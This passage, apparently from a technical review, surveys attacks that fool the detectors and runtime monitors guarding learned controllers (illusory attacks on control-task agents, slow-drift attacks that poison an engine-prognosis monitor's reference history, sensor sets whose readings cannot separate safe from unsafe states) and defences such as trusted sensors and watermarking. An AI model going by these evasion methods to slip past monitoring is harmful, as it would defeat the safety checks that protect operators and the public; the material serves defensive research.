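Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested ε-illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks. The agent balances a pole or a pendulum in two of them and moves a legged robot forward in the other two. A learned detector scored each step, and a CUSUM test combined the scores, with its threshold set to give false alarms in 3% of episodes. The table compares an ordinary attack with an ε-illusory one at the same perturbation budget.

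| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, ordinary attack | Reward, illusory attack | Ordinary attacks caught | Illusory attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | 100% | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 11 | 100% | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 100% | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 96% | 1.6% |

The illusory attacks set off the alarm about as often as no attack, or less often. They did about two-thirds as much damage as the ordinary attack in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, 71% as much in Hopper and nearly as much in CartPole. Removing all statistical trace can weaken the attack further. In Hopper, a version designed to have zero divergence lowered the reward only from 958 to 679.

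Ten people watched short videos of the pole and pendulum tasks and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory clip. They marked more than 80% of the ordinary attacks as different, but only 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the unattacked videos. They therefore could not distinguish the illusory attacks from normal behaviour, though ten viewers are too few to rule out a small difference.

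Besides control of the observations, the attacker needs an accurate model of how the system moves and a record of the agent's past actions. Training the illusory attacks took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for the ordinary ones. The four tasks are also far simpler than driving, because a handful of numbers describes each step. To do the same to a car's camera, an attacker would have to produce a convincing street scene that changes correctly with every turn of the wheel.

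The researchers adjusted ε to the sensitivity of the detector they used, so the experiment doesn't show that every detector would miss these attacks. In HalfCheetah, the attack caused no alarms, while unattacked episodes caused them 3.1% of the time. The attacked trajectories may have looked unusually regular, so a test for suspiciously low scores might have caught them.

### When the attacker shapes the history

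*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests a detector that uses a physical rule. A neural network predicts from an aircraft engine's sensor readings how many operating cycles remain before failure. That number should never rise, and should fall by at most one per cycle. The monitor adjusts the last 30 predictions it accepted for the cycles that have passed since each one, then compares the new prediction with their median. It leaves predictions that trigger an alarm out of this history.

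The table compares this monitor with other defences on simulated engine data. It gives the share of readings from healthy engines on which an attack could trigger an unnecessary order for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack designed around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 4% | 49% |
| Outlier detector on the sensor data | 0% | 50% |
| Alarm when the prediction is too uncertain | 24% | 93% |
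| Physical rule | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector caught the first attack every time but missed the second attack half the time. The physical rule performed much better, but in this test the attacker could alter only one window of data, and the earlier history was clean.

A second test let attacks continue over time on 100 engines. On every engine, the monitor caught two simpler attacks before they did harm. When the attacker kept each change just small enough to pass, the monitor caught no attacks in time. Every accepted prediction entered the history, so the reference moved with the attack, and 64% of readings from healthy engines led to a false maintenance order. This idealised attacker could choose any prediction within reach of the perturbation, so a real one would probably do less damage. In flight tests, detectors have also missed small biases that accumulated over time.

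The monitor only loosely limits how fast the attacker can move the prediction. Pushing an engine from the maximum prediction of 125 cycles to a false maintenance order takes at least four windows. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried updating the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, which reduced the attacker's success rate from 64% to 48%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 66%, because the older reference no longer described the engine well and the monitor had to accept a wider range of predictions.

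### Two situations with the same readings

Sometimes the available measurements aren't enough to determine whether a system is safe. Suppose four sensors report the load on part of a mobile network, where anything above 1 is an overload, and an attacker may control up to two of them. If two sensors report 0.6 and the other two report 1.2, either pair could be correct, so no detector that reads only these sensors can tell whether the network is overloaded. Adding a fifth sensor would make this possible if the attacker could still control only two, because at least three of the five would be honest.

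In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a general version for sensors that measure different but related quantities over time. In the system he studies, a monitor switches from a learned controller to a verified fallback when the network nears an unsafe state. Without measurement noise, the monitor can both guarantee safety against q altered channels and avoid interrupting a network that is well within its safe range only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining readings still determine whether the network is safe.

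He demonstrated this in a simulated network of six cells with eight measurement channels. An attacker who controlled two channels produced an unsafe sequence with exactly the same readings as a safe one. When the monitor treated the readings as coming from the safe sequence, the load passed its limit at step 16, when the monitor's estimate was 65 times too low. A more cautious monitor, which acted on the worst state consistent with the readings, kept the load below 0.6 but had to switch to the fallback at step 13. This prevented the attacker from causing an overload, but not from taking the learned controller out of service.

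The attack depends on an accurate model of the network. When Al-Eryani introduced random errors of 1% into the attacker's model, the attack left a trace above the assumed noise level in 92% of trials. With errors of 0.5%, this fell to 76%.

His attacker can send any value on the channels it controls. An attacker limited to faint changes in a video has less freedom, because a change of 8/255 cannot make a street with a pedestrian identical to an empty one. The image still contains the evidence, and the difficulty, as in Tramèr's proof, is building a system that uses it reliably. The evidence can disappear if the attacker can replace the data entirely, or if the two situations differ by less than the sensor noise, as with a slow drift in speed.

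### Defences outside the detector

A sensor that the attacker cannot influence can restore the missing evidence. Two trusted counters inside the base stations let Al-Eryani's network tolerate one corrupted channel, and a third let it tolerate corruption of all six channels that relied on handset reports. Two counters next to each other worked better than two far apart on this network, so computing the best positions is safer than relying on intuition.

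Authenticated data links prevent an attacker from altering frames between the camera and the computer, but not from changing the scene in front of the lens. A camera would correctly sign its image of a vehicle in adversarial camouflage or a room lit by a flickering lamp. Al-Eryani makes the same point about phones, which can accurately report radio conditions that their owner deliberately created.

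Keeping the detector's design secret offers little protection, since attacks often carry over between similar models. For one of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, and the attack worked just as well. Making fresh random choices on every run helps more, because the attacker cannot know them in advance. On CIFAR-10, the randomised detector forced the attacker to use a perturbation five times larger, though a person still could not see it.

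The controller can also add small secret variations to its commands and check that the sensor readings change in response, a method called watermarking. A car might vary its braking slightly and look for the matching change in speed. This should expose recorded or simulated sensor data that doesn't reflect the commands, but an attacker who can read the commands, as in the illusory attacks, could fake the expected response.

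A system that cannot rule out an attack can still limit the damage, as the cautious network monitor did by switching to the fallback. The attacker may then try to set off the alarm. In a separate test, Arunkumar and colleagues designed a perturbation to trigger their monitor as often as possible. With it, 96% of maintenance decisions went to a human planner. They point out that such an attack is at least conspicuous, and suggest watching for a sudden rise in alarms across all engines and limiting how many each engine can raise.
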